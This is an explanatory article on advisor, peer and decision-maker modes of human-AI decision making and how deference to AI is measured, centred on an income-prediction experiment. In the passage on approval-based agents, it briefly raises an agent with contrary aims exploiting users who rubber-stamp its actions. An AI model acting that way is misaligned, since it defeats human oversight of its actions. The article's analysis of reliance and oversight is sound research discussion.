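# Does an AI's role as advisor, peer or decision-maker change how much people defer to it?

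## Advisor, peer and decision-maker modes explained

In human-AI decision making, a person and an AI system both take part in settling a question, such as whether a bank should grant a loan or an investor should buy a stock. A collaboration mode, or mode for short, sets who answers, who sees what, and whose answer becomes the final decision. In advisor mode, the AI advises a person, who then decides. In peer mode, the AI and the person count as equals, and a rule combines their answers. In decision-maker mode, the AI decides while the person watches.

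People defer to an AI when they let its answer replace or override their own judgement. Deferring helps them when the AI is right but hurts them when it is wrong, so designers have reason to ask whether the mode they choose makes people defer more. This is hard to answer because changing the mode usually changes several other things too.

### One prediction, three modes

A common task in this research is predicting from a short profile whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) used it in *As Confidence Aligns* to compare the three modes. Participants saw eight attributes, including age, occupation, years of education and weekly working hours, and used a slider to give both an answer and the probability that it was correct. The AI, a statistical model that combines the outputs of many decision trees, also gave an answer and a probability.

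Suppose the profile describes a married, 38-year-old office manager who works 45 hours a week. The person judging the profile answers "above $50,000" and is 65% sure. The AI answers "below" with 80% confidence.

In advisor mode, the person sees the AI's answer and its 80%, then enters their own answer, which is final. They can switch to "below", or stay with "above" and perhaps lower their confidence.

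In peer mode, a rule determines the final decision after the person and the AI have both answered. Li and colleagues chose the answer with the higher confidence and broke ties at random. The AI's 80% confidence is higher than the person's 65%, so the final decision is "below", even if the person still thinks the AI is wrong. If the person had reported 85%, the final decision would have been "above".

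In decision-maker mode, the AI's answer of "below" becomes the decision at once, whether the person was 51% or 100% sure of "above".

The same two opinions, the person's and the AI's, can lead to different decisions in different modes. Only the final decision in advisor mode shows whether the person accepted the AI's answer, so deference is hard to measure across modes.

Advisor mode is the most common of the three outside the laboratory. Li and colleagues give the example of an investor who weighs an AI's suggestion against their own reading of the market. They attribute the mode's popularity to worries about risk, fairness and accountability, because an AI's predictions are probabilistic and someone has to answer for errors in finance, medicine or law. Peer mode is mostly a research topic so far. In one version, a person and an AI each propose a stock price, and the outcome depends on how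 closely they agree. Decision-maker mode suits tasks where the AI reliably does at least as well as people. For example, Waymo's software makes all the normal driving decisions for its robotaxis, and remote staff help in exceptional situations.

### Confidence and calibration

AI confidence is the AI's displayed probability that its answer is correct. Self-confidence is a person's stated probability that their own answer is correct. Both apply to a single case, whereas accuracy is the share of correct answers over many cases. An AI with 80% accuracy might show 95% confidence on one profile and 60% on the next.

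Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the actual rate of correct answers. Imagine a person who judges 40 profiles. On 20 of them they report 60% confidence and get 12 right, which is exactly 60%. On the other 20 they report 90% confidence and get 14 right, which is only 70%. This person is well calibrated when unsure and overconfident when sure. Researchers often condense such a record into one number, the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, take the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

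ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Here that gives ½ × 0 + ½ × 0.20 = 0.10. Zero would be perfect.

Comparing overall averages is a weaker check, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Someone who reports 60% confidence on 20 profiles and gets 18 right, then reports 90% on another 20 and gets 12 right, has an average confidence of 75% and an accuracy of 75%. Yet their ECE is 0.30, and they do better when they feel less sure. The AI that Li and colleagues showed their participants got 32 of 40 profiles right with an average confidence of 80.40%, and they regard it as close to well calibrated. The two averages nearly match, but this doesn't establish that the AI was right more often on the profiles where it showed more confidence.

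How much calibration matters depends on the mode. In advisor mode, the AI's confidence is a cue that the person can use or ignore. In peer mode under the higher-confidence rule, the decision goes to whoever reports higher confidence, so miscalibration directly affects the decisions. The person from the first example, who is right 70% of the time when reporting 90% confidence, would overrule an AI that reports 80% and is right 80% of the time. In decision-maker mode, neither party's confidence affects the outcome, although low AI confidence might prompt a supervisor to look more closely.

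### What a mode bundles together

Up to five features can change when a designer moves from one mode to another. The table shows how Li and colleagues built them.

| Feature | Advisor mode | Peer mode | Decision-maker mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers first | The person | The person | The person, though this answer has no effect on the decision |
| What the person then sees | The AI's answer and confidence | The AI's answer and confidence, then the combined decision | The AI's answer and confidence; the answer is the decision |
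| Who has the final say | The person | A rule: the higher confidence wins | The AI |
| How the AI is presented | As an advisor | As a collaborator of equal status | As a decision-maker under the person's supervision |
| What counts toward the person's bonus | Accuracy of the person's final decisions | Accuracy of the combined decisions | Accuracy of the person's own answers |

The researchers deliberately kept the top row the same throughout. They asked for each participant's answer first, which gave them a record of what that person thought before the AI could influence it. In working systems, the order is often reversed. A loan officer, for example, may open a file with the score already at the top of the page and never form a separate opinion.

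The information a person sees can also vary within a mode. An advisor may or may not show its confidence, a peer can add an explanation, and the person may or may not learn afterwards whether an answer was correct. Li and colleagues varied this feedback separately from the mode. In each mode, half of the participants were told immediately whether an answer was correct and half were not.

Most people tell the modes apart by decision control, or the final say, which is the person's power to set, change or veto the final decision. The AI's presentation is much easier to change, since a designer can call the same software an assistant, a teammate or a supervisor without altering anything else. If that alone changes how much people defer to the AI, then some of a mode's effect comes from its label.

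Participants could earn $2 for any stage of the experiment in which accuracy exceeded 90%. In the joint stage, this bonus depended on the final decisions for the advisor and peer groups, but on participants' own answers for the decision-maker group, even though those answers didn't affect the final decisions. A bonus tied to the AI's decisions would have been out of reach for the decision-maker group, because the AI was right exactly 80% of the time. Paying for their own answers gave this group a reason that a real supervisor might lack to keep making careful predictions. In peer mode, a participant who suspects that the AI is better at the task has an incentive to report low confidence, because the team's score can rise if the AI's answer is chosen. Their stated confidence would then partly reflect tactics.

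Because the modes differ in several features at once, any of those features could explain why people defer more in one mode than in another. If people defer equally, the effects of two features may have cancelled out. For instance, having the final say in advisor mode might make people keep their own answers, while another feature of that mode makes them defer. Separating these effects requires experiments that change one feature and keep the others constant.

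### From levels of automation to the roles of the user

Engineers were ranking arrangements like these decades before chatbots. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which sorts companies' in-house AI agents by risk, traces the tradition to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea machines. Such scales run from full human control to full automation, and critics objected that they reduce different functions to one dimension.

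Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, separated four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. A machine can take over each to a different degree. They also argued that automation changes what people do rather than merely replacing it, so the choice of what to automate matters. In all three modes of the income task, the AI does the same analysis of the same profile. The modes differ at the step of choosing an answer, and nobody carries anything out afterwards.

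Carrying things out is what AI agents add. An agent in this sense is a software system, built around one or more AI models, that takes actions such as browsing the web or running code. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels of autonomy and name each after the role left to the user. They follow a single request through all five, a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, and keep the model and its tools the same:

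- As an operator, the user plans and does the research, while the agent suggests search queries or summarises a document on request.
- As a collaborator, the user edits a shared plan, splits the tasks with the agent, and can take over the agent's share at any time.
- As a consultant, the user gives feedback and preferences to an agent that leads the work. They can pause it and request changes, but may have no way to take control.
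- As an approver, the user hears from the agent only when it gets stuck, needs a password or wants a signature on a consequential action.
- As an observer, the user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and that is all.

The operator's position is close to advisor mode, and the observer's is close to decision-maker mode. The collaborator's position resembles peer mode only loosely. In peer mode, both parties answer the same question and neither has priority, whereas collaborators divide the work and the user can take over. Consultants and approvers match none of the three modes, because they have a say over only some steps of a long task.

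The label "consultant" can mean that a person is in charge or that the AI is, depending on whether a scale names the AI's role or the user's. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and benchmarks, includes a scale of each kind. An "AI as a consultant" does substantive work only when a person calls on it, while a "user as a consultant" advises an agent that plans and acts on its own initiative. Shorter scales avoid this problem by naming the activity. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) asked people which AI advisor, if any, they would consult, let draft a message or let act for them. The share of choices for "none" rose from 12% for consulting to 38% for acting.

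Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent can be required to consult its user before every action, and a weak one can run unattended on a simple job. If they are right, designers can choose the mode however capable the model is. Their levels, however, describe what users are able to do, and users may do much less. To place an agent on the scale, they propose running it with a standby user and finding the least user involvement with which it still passes its tasks. That would measure how much help the agent needs, but not how attentive users are once it is in service.

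### Hard cases

Definitions that rest on formal powers get into difficulty when people hold a power and never use it. A useful test is to ask what happens if the person does nothing. In advisor mode, no decision comes about, because the decision waits for the person. In decision-maker mode, the AI's answer takes effect. (In peer mode the person has no further move once they have answered, so the question doesn't arise.)

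The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has dealt with a case very close to that of an advisor whose advice nobody refuses. SCHUFA, a private German company, supplies clients such as banks with scores that estimate how likely a consumer is to do something, such as repay a loan. A woman was refused a loan after SCHUFA had passed negative information about her to the lender. When she asked for her data, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method in broad terms, but it cited trade secrecy and refused to reveal which elements went into the score or how they were weighted. It also claimed, in effect, to be only an advisor, because its clients made the actual decisions.

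Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A court in Wiesbaden asked whether producing a credit score counts as such a decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU ruled that it does if the score plays a determining role in the granting of credit. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. The calculation was plainly automated, and the Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

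The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not owe OQ the explanation that the law requires for automated decisions, and the bank could not give her one, because lenders generally don't know how the score works. Under the ruling, such scoring is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. According to the law firm Michalsons, the question of whether German law supplied a valid exception went back to the Wiesbaden court.

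By the do-nothing test, the bank is still in advisor mode, since there is neither a loan nor a refusal until it acts. The CJEU instead considered how much weight the score carries in practice, and it set no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. That may be enough for legal purposes, but it is incomplete evidence of deference. The finding about refusals covers only low scores and does not show how many of the same applicants the banks would have refused without any score. A bank that follows nearly every low score may therefore be deferring to the scores, or it may agree with them.

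The GDPR is under revision. The European Commission published proposed amendments on 19 November 2025, described in Mondaq's *EU Proposes Sweeping Reforms To The GDPR, Cookie Rules, Data Act*. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). That position is not law; The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reported that the European Parliament had yet to adopt its own and that negotiations between the institutions would follow. It is still unclear whether or how the final text will change Article 22.

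**A decision-maker whose veto is never used.** Suppose software approves or rejects a thousand loans a day, and a supervisor who can reverse any of them reverses none in a year. This is decision-maker mode, because the software's answer stands unless the supervisor acts. But the supervisor's position differs less than the label suggests from that of someone who decides with an AI's advice. Li and colleagues left interventions out of their version of this mode partly because a supervisor who steps in is, in effect, deciding with an AI advisor. The same is true of a supervisor who reads every file and agrees each time, whereas one who never opens a file decides nothing. Neither supervisor vetoes anything, so only a record of what the supervisor independently thought about some of the files could distinguish the two cases.

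The kind of veto also matters. The observer in Feng and colleagues' scheme can only shut down the whole agent. Someone with only that power might well let a single bad loan through, because blocking it would also stop the rest of the agent's work.

**An agent that requests approval at each step** does nothing until the user clicks, so each step is a small case of advisor mode, and Feng and colleagues would call the agent's autonomy low however capable it is. But the situation differs from the income task in two ways that could make people more compliant. The user sees the proposal before forming a view, and agreeing takes one click while working out an alternative takes effort. The form of the request matters too. When the report is nearly done, an agent built to treat the user as an approver picks a format and asks the user to confirm it, while one built to treat the user as a consultant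 may ask what they want from the report. A user who rejects the proposed format gets other options, but the agent has picked those too.

Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open problems of the approver's role. Users who have stopped paying attention approve actions they didn't intend, and an agent with aims contrary to theirs could exploit this. Some company frameworks treat an agent as more dangerous if it can complete a risky task, such as earning its own revenue, without help. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that fails alone but succeeds after one simple approval would count as safer under such a rule, although in practice it carries much the same risk.

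## What counts as deferring to an AI

A user who approves an agent's proposal may have checked it, approved it despite doubts, or never read it. The user deferred only in the last two cases, so a measure of deference needs to capture both what people did and what they would have done without the AI. Most researchers call this behaviour reliance, and the standard measures are named after it.

### Trust, agreement, delegation and confidence

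Trust is an attitude, roughly the expectation that a system will help when the outcome is uncertain, and it may not match how people behave. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, that people sometimes have to rely on a system they don't trust much, and that they may trust a system highly just because it tends to agree with them.

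In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) found that tailoring an AI's arguments to people changed their decisions without detectably changing their trust in it. In the study, 240 people ranked three pharmaceutical stocks, discussed them with an AI that argued for a ranking assigned in advance, and then ranked them again. For half of them, the AI framed its arguments around their demographics and values. In this group, 59.2% reconsidered their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the others, and the odds of a larger move toward the AI's ranking were roughly double (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 3.38). Ratings of the AI's trustworthiness, correctness and intelligence did not detectably differ between the groups. Measuring only trust would therefore have missed the effect on decisions, although a study of this size could also have missed a small difference in trust.

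People can agree with an AI without deferring to it. In the advisor mode of Li and colleagues' study, participants' final answers matched the AI's in 88% of cases, but in 69% of cases they had given that answer before they saw the AI's.

Delegation comes earlier than deference. People delegate when they hand over a task before they know the AI's answer, so they may never form a judgement that the answer could override. Park and colleagues studied delegation when they asked people which AI advisor, if any, they would let act for them. Making an AI the decision-maker is also delegation, but in experiments the researcher usually does it.

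Confidence alignment is a change in how sure people feel. Li and colleagues measured it as a gap between two averages:

confidence gap = |average self-confidence − average AI confidence|

A smaller gap means more alignment, but the gap doesn't take into account which answer people are confident in. People's confidence can therefore align with the AI's while its answer wins less often. In the earlier example, the person was 65% sure that the office manager earned "above $50,000", while the AI was 80% sure of "below". If the person became 80% sure of "above", their confidence would match the AI's perfectly, but they would oppose its answer more firmly. In peer mode, this change would also turn a certain win for the AI into a tie.

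### One hundred decisions

Suppose that people judge 100 income profiles in advisor mode, using a screen called interface A. The AI is right on 80 profiles and wrong on 20. People answer once before they see the AI's answer and once afterwards. These numbers are invented:

| Before the AI's answer appears | Cases | Then change to the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Person and AI both right | 48 | – |
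| Person and AI both wrong | 12 | – |
| Only the AI right | 32 | 24 |
| Only the person right | 8 | 4 |

For simplicity, nobody abandons an answer that the AI shares. The two most common measures of behaviour are then:

agreement fraction = final answers that match the AI's ÷ all decisions = (60 + 28) ÷ 100 = 88%

switch fraction = changes to the AI's answer ÷ initial disagreements = 28 ÷ 40 = 70%

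The agreement fraction includes the 60 cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start. The switch fraction excludes them, so it measures deference better, but it doesn't show whether switching was wise.

People can also move part of the way toward the AI. For numerical answers, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final answer − first answer| ÷ |AI's answer − first answer|

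The person is 65% sure of "above", and the AI gives that answer a probability of 20%. If the person stays with "above" but drops to 55%, the weight of advice is 10 ÷ 45, or about 0.22, although the switch fraction would record no change. A rise to 75% would also score 0.22, because the formula ignores direction, so researchers have to check which way people moved. For yes-or-no answers, the weight is 1 when a person switches and 0 when they don't, so its average over the 40 disagreements is the switch fraction, 70%.

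Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Researchers broadly share these definitions but turn them into different formulas. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommender*, divide by the number of wrong or correct AI answers:

over-reliance = wrong final answers when the AI is wrong ÷ wrong AI answers = (12 + 4) ÷ 20 = 80%

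under-reliance = wrong final answers when the AI is right ÷ correct AI answers = 8 ÷ 80 = 10%

Li and colleagues count only cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed, and divide by the total number of tasks. That gives 4 ÷ 100, or 4%, for over-reliance and 8 ÷ 100, or 8%, for under-reliance. The formulas that Raees and Papangelis list divide by the number of initial disagreements instead, which gives 4 ÷ 40, or 10%, for over-reliance and 8 ÷ 40, or 20%, for under-reliance.

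The same behaviour thus amounts to 80%, 10% or 4% over-reliance. The figures differ partly because their denominators differ, and partly because the 80% includes the 12 cases in which people were wrong before they saw the AI's answer. These cases are weak evidence of deference, since people would probably have made the same mistakes alone. One reason to count them anyway is that people failed to catch the AI's error, perhaps because its agreement reassured them.

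The formula in Ma and colleagues' study also counts some rejections of the AI's answer as over-reliance, because participants sorted news items into three categories. For example, a case counts as over-reliance if the AI chose "business", the person chose "entertainment" and the right answer was "politics".

Two newer measures use only the cases where deferring determines whether the final answer is right. Relative AI reliance is the share of a person's initial errors that they correct when the AI is right, here 24 ÷ 32, or 75%. Relative self-reliance is the share of initially right answers that they keep when the AI is wrong, here 4 ÷ 8, or 50%. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 10 used the first and 9 the second.

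### When the measures disagree

Suppose interface B uses the same AI and the same 100 profiles, but shows the typical income for each occupation from the start. People's first answers improve. The person and the AI are both right in 72 cases and both wrong in 8. Only the AI is right in 8 cases, and people switch in 4 of them. Only the person is right in 12 cases, and people switch in 6 of them.

| Measure | Interface A | Interface B |
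|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | 88% | 90% |
| Switch fraction | 70% | 50% |
| Over-reliance, per wrong AI answer | 80% | 70% |
| Over-reliance, per initial disagreement | 10% | 30% |
| Over-reliance, per decision | 4% | 6% |
| Under-reliance, per correct AI answer | 10% | 5% |
| Under-reliance, per initial disagreement | 20% | 20% |
| Under-reliance, per decision | 8% | 4% |
| Relative AI reliance | 75% | 50% |
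| Relative self-reliance | 50% | 50% |
| Correct answers before and after advice | 56, then 76 | 84, then 82 |

People agree with the AI more often under interface B than under interface A, but they switch to its answer less often. Which interface leads to more over-reliance depends on the formula used to measure it. By choosing a single measure, a designer can therefore determine which interface looks better, perhaps without noticing.

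With real clinicians, too, how often they agree with an AI reveals little about how often they switch to its answer. *Under what influence*, by Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, applied a set of measures to four studies of medical diagnosis. The paper reports a total of 330 clinicians and about 15,000 decisions, although the four samples it lists add up to 314 people. Final diagnoses matched the AI's in 72% of cases in a study of spinal X-rays and 71% in a study of knee MRI scans. But clinicians changed to the AI's answer in 19% of the X-ray cases and only 3% of the MRI cases. The 19% figure is fragile because it comes from seven orthopaedists who each judged 12 images. The AI was simulated in the other three studies, and one of those, on endoscopy videos, supplied about 12,000 of the decisions.

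Campagner and colleagues define "deference strength" as the number of changes toward the AI divided by all recommendations, not by initial disagreements. They argue that a rate based only on disagreements is less certain because it rests on fewer cases. That is true, but dividing by all recommendations makes the result depend again on how often users' first answers happen to match the AI's. Deference strength is 28% for interface A and 10% for interface B, partly because A's users had twice as many initial disagreements with the AI.

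Their influence index instead subtracts the person's agreement with the AI before the advice from their agreement after it, with both corrected for chance. It was 0.27 for the X-rays and about zero for the MRI scans. The index removes the agreement that existed from the start, but it doesn't account for how far agreement could have risen, which is 40 points when it goes from 60% to 88% and 20 points when it goes from 80% to 90%.

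They also propose a measure that counts some cases of agreement as appropriate reliance. If the person and the AI are both right throughout, the case counts only if the person's confidence rises. A clinician who was right and fully confident from the start cannot meet this condition. That may help explain why the chance-corrected score for appropriate reliance was negative in the X-ray study, even though the odds of a correct diagnosis doubled with the AI's help.

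### How much deference is right?

The usual definition of appropriate reliance is to follow the AI when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Nobody can do this reliably, because people don't know in advance which answers are wrong. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, therefore compare people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and always picks the answer, the person's or the AI's, that is more likely to be right. They define the level of reliance as a conditional probability:

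reliance level = P(final answer is the AI's | the AI's answer differs from the person's)

In a yes-or-no task, a person's level of reliance is the switch fraction, which is how often they adopt the AI's answer when it differs from their own. The fraction is undefined when the two answers match, because nobody can tell which one the person followed. People over-rely if their level of reliance is higher than an ideal decision-maker's and under-rely if it is lower.

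Applying this to the invented numbers requires a generous assumption that each profile contains enough information to work out who is right. Under interface A, the ideal decision-maker would side with the AI in 32 of the 40 disagreements, or 80%. Users did so in 70%, so they under-relied. Under interface B, the ideal decision-maker would side with the AI in 8 of the 20 disagreements, or 40%. Users did so in 50%, so they over-relied. Yet over-reliance per wrong AI answer was higher under A.

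Guo and colleagues then split the lost accuracy into reliance loss, which comes from switching too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from switching in the wrong cases. With interface A, perfect choices would yield 88 correct answers. Someone who switched 28 times, as actual users did, but always in the best cases, would get 84. Actual users got 76, so they lost 4 answers to the rate of switching and 8 to poor selection. With interface B, the scores are 92, 90 and 82, a loss of 2 and 8 answers. Both groups need help telling the AI's good answers from its bad ones, and would gain little from a general message to trust it more or less.

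Guo and colleagues found the same pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations failed to improve performance because they made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI too often, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss in performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions.

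This framework is hard to apply when every case is unique, because researchers have to estimate what an ideal decision-maker could have known, and the estimate depends on how they group similar cases. It also assumes a choice between two answers, so it doesn't suit tasks where people can choose an answer in between.

### Which measures exist in which mode

All of these formulas assume that a person makes the final decision. Raees and Papangelis found this assumption in every view of appropriate reliance that they reviewed. The assumption holds only in advisor mode. The formulas can still be calculated in the other modes, but the results don't measure what the formulas were designed to measure.

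| Measure | Advisor mode | Peer mode, higher confidence wins | Decision-maker mode, no veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement of the final decision with the AI | Prior agreement plus the person's changes | Prior agreement plus the rule's choices | Always 100% |
| Switch fraction | Share of disagreements in which the person changed | Share of disagreements that the AI won | Always 100% |
| Over-reliance, per wrong AI answer | Errors in the person's final answers | Errors in the combined answers | Always 100% in a yes-or-no task |
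| Under-reliance, per correct AI answer | Errors in the person's final answers | Errors in the combined answers | Always 0% |
| Confidence gap | Available | Available | Available |

In peer mode, the rule switches the final answer to the AI's when the AI reports higher confidence than the person. If the AI reported the higher confidence in 30 of interface A's 40 disagreements, the "switch fraction" would be 75%, slightly above the 70% in advisor mode, even if nobody had changed their mind. Li and colleagues therefore describe over-reliance in peer mode as a property of the decision-making mechanism.

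When the AI is the decision-maker and people have no veto, the switch fraction is 100% by design, even if every observer thinks the AI is useless. Li and colleagues did not measure reliance in this mode. They compared the confidence gap across modes, since it is the only measure that exists in all three.

### What a fair comparison needs

The simplest way to get comparable switch fractions is to ask for a private final answer in every mode. People would answer, see the AI's answer, and answer again, whether or not the second answer affected the decision. Li and colleagues asked for a second answer only in advisor mode, but they could have collected one in each of the other two modes with one more slider response.

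Participants need a reason to take their private answers seriously, so researchers should pay them the same amount for accuracy in each mode. Even then, private answers measure what people accept as true, not what they will act on. A supervisor may privately think the AI is wrong and still let its decision stand.

Researchers can add a veto to find out whether people act on their doubts. They can then measure deference as the share of disagreements in which the supervisor lets the AI's answer stand. Overruling the AI should take the same effort as it does in advisor mode, so that the comparison is fair. If a veto requires a written justification while an advisor's user only moves a slider, any difference in deference may come from the extra effort rather than the AI's role. Adding a veto also means that the supervisor is no longer purely observing.

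**Later unaided tasks** avoid the problem of who has the final say, because everyone works alone again. Li and colleagues included 40 such tasks to see whether changes in confidence lasted. To detect lasting deference, a study would need an AI with a recognisable error, such as consistently underestimating the incomes of part-time workers. If people repeated that error on new profiles more often after one mode than after another, the AI's judgement would have replaced their own to a greater extent in that mode. This test would miss people who deferred to the AI while working with it but later returned to their own views.

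Asking people for their own answer before they see the AI's may change how much they rely on it. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues in which people predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. People's reliance was closer to the ideal level when they answered before seeing the AI's prediction than when they saw it from the start. A study that always asks first may therefore misrepresent how people rely on working systems that show the AI's answer at once.

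Researchers can get around this by randomising what the AI recommends. Rahman and colleagues assigned the AI one of the six possible stock rankings regardless of what the participant had chosen. This design lets researchers compare the final answers of people who received different recommendations, even if nobody gave a first answer. It also works when there is no single correct answer and over-reliance can't be defined. It is harder to justify where bad advice could do real harm.

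Whatever the design, a study should use the same AI and the same questions in each mode so that the disagreements are comparable, and it should include enough wrong AI answers to study. In Li and colleagues' joint stage, the AI was wrong on only 8 of 40 profiles, and a participant could be misled only on those of the 8 that they had first judged correctly. Researchers can also publish the number of cases for every combination of first answer, AI answer and final answer. A yes-or-no question has only eight combinations, and readers can calculate any of the switching and reliance measures from the counts.

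## The experiment that compared all three modes

Li and colleagues put all three modes into one experiment to test whether people's self-confidence moves toward an AI's confidence, as it does toward a partner's when two people make decisions together. If it does, comparing their confidence is a less reliable way to tell who is likely to be right, which is a problem for a system that gives each decision to the more confident party. The researchers weren't trying to measure deference.

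The researchers found that people's self-confidence moved toward the AI's confidence, and they detected no effect of the mode on this shift. Their university has since presented the result as evidence that seeing an AI's confidence matters more than having control over the decision. That interpretation relies on assumptions the experiment did not test, and it has little bearing on deference.

### Three stages of forty profiles

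The participants were 270 US adults who signed up through Connect, an online platform for paid research. Their average age was 36.6, and 62.2% had at least a bachelor's degree. Li and colleagues paid them $6 for about half an hour's work, plus any accuracy bonuses. They randomly assigned 45 people to each of six groups, one for each mode with feedback and one for each mode without it.

A tutorial explained the task and showed how income varied with each attribute in the profiles. Participants then judged 120 profiles in three stages of 40. They worked alone in stage 1, which gave a baseline for their self-confidence. In stage 2 they worked with the AI, and in stage 3 they worked alone again. In each stage, everyone judged the same 40 profiles in random order.

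The researchers picked the stage 2 profiles by hand to give the AI 80% accuracy and an average confidence of 80.40%. Its confidence had a standard deviation of 9.64 percentage points across profiles. The AI was clearly more accurate than the average participant. Participants' own answers, including those they gave in stage 2 before seeing the AI's, were right 63.85% of the time.

### What each group saw on screen

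Participants moved a slider left of the middle for "below $50,000" and right for "above". Its distance from the middle showed their confidence, from 51% near the middle to 100% at either end. In stage 2, after seeing the AI's answer and confidence, people in advisor mode used a slider again to enter their final answer and confidence. In the other two modes, the system displayed the final decision, and participants had no way to intervene, even those who were supposed to be supervising the AI.

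Participants in the feedback groups then learned whether their own answer and the AI's were correct. In advisor and peer modes, they also learned whether the final decision was correct. They received feedback on their own answers in stages 1 and 3 too. The other groups learned their scores only at the end of the experiment.

The peer and decision-maker screens were therefore very similar. The two modes also had the same outcome when participants disagreed with the AI and were less confident than it was.

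### Confidence moved toward the AI's

The confidence gap, the distance between a participant's average self-confidence and the AI's, shrank by about two-fifths of a standard deviation from stage 1 to stage 2 (Cohen's d = −0.421). In stage 3, when participants no longer had the AI, the gap was still smaller than in stage 1 (d = −0.297), so about 70% of the change remained. Both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001).

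The change was modest in absolute terms. In advisor mode, the stage 2 gap averaged 7.94 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 5.21. If the gap varied about as much in the other groups and stages, a d of −0.421 is roughly two percentage points.

The mode made no detectable difference to the gap (F(2,264) = 0.514, p = 0.599). If the modes had no effect, about 60% of such experiments would produce differences at least this large.

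### Feedback weakened the shift

Feedback made a difference (p = 0.024 for the interaction between stage and feedback). The table shows how much the confidence gap shrank from stage 1, in standard deviations.

| | Stage 2, with the AI | Stage 3, alone again |
|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 0.527 | 0.410 |
| With feedback | 0.315 | 0.184 |

Li and colleagues conclude that feedback reduced alignment both while people worked with the AI and afterwards. With feedback, the remaining difference in stage 3 was not significant (p = 0.092), but this doesn't mean the effect had disappeared. After the AI was removed, the gap widened again by about the same amount in both conditions, 0.117 without feedback and 0.131 with it. So feedback seems to have limited how much people aligned with the AI while it was there, but there is no sign that it made the effect fade faster.

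They attribute this to people's knowledge of their own performance. Someone who keeps learning that they are right about 64% of the time has a reason to lower their confidence toward 64%, which moves it away from the AI's 80%. If this is correct, feedback would not always weaken alignment. With an AI whose average confidence was 65%, the feedback and the AI would both move the person's confidence in the same direction, and feedback could make alignment look stronger.

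The stage 2 feedback also included both how often participants were right and how often the AI was. Either could have affected participants' confidence, and the experiment did not separate the two effects.

### Why alignment can worsen calibration

If people become more confident without becoming more accurate, their calibration changes. Li and colleagues measured calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE), the weighted average distance between confidence and accuracy. They sorted each participant's 40 answers in a stage into four bins of equal width.

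ECE comes from machine-learning research, where *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), which Li and colleagues cite, made it the main measure of a model's calibration. Researchers can test a model on thousands of cases, whereas these participants gave only 40 answers per stage. If a perfectly calibrated person reports 70% confidence on each of ten profiles, they will get seven right on average, but luck will often produce five or nine. With ten answers in each of four bins, even that person would have an ECE of about 0.10 on average. Individual scores are therefore noisy, and an ECE above zero is weak evidence that someone misjudges their own ability.

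Whether alignment helps or harms someone's calibration depends on where their confidence lies relative to their own accuracy and the AI's confidence. Li and colleagues distinguish four types of user:

| Type | Confidence compared with own accuracy | Confidence compared with the AI's | People in stage 2 | People in stage 3 | Effect of moving toward the AI's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Too high | Higher | 25 | 29 | Calibration improves |
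| B | Too high | Lower | 201 | 194 | Calibration worsens |
| C | Too low | Higher | 0 | 0 | Calibration worsens |
| D | Too low | Lower | 44 | 47 | Calibration improves, then may worsen |

A type B participant who is right 64% of the time and reports an average confidence of 70%, for example, is overconfident by 6 points. If the AI's influence raises their confidence to 75%, that gap grows to 11 points. A type D participant who is right 66% of the time but only 62% confident would benefit from a rise to 66%. A rise to 75% would leave them overconfident by 9 points, a larger error than their original 4 points of underconfidence. Type C is empty because it would require someone to be right more than 80% of the time and still underrate themselves.

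About three-quarters of the participants were type B in stage 2, so alignment would have harmed most people's calibration. If the AI were less accurate and less confident, more people would start out with higher confidence than the AI. Li and colleagues point out that alignment could then improve calibration overall by reducing overconfidence.

They supported this account with correlations between the ECE and the confidence gap, holding accuracy constant. In stage 2, the correlation was 0.985 for type A, −0.797 for type B and 0.313 for type D. These results follow largely from how the types are defined. For example, a type B participant's confidence lies between their accuracy and the AI's 80.40%, so if accuracy stays fixed, moving closer to the AI's confidence means moving away from accuracy. The correlations don't show that the AI made anyone's calibration worse.

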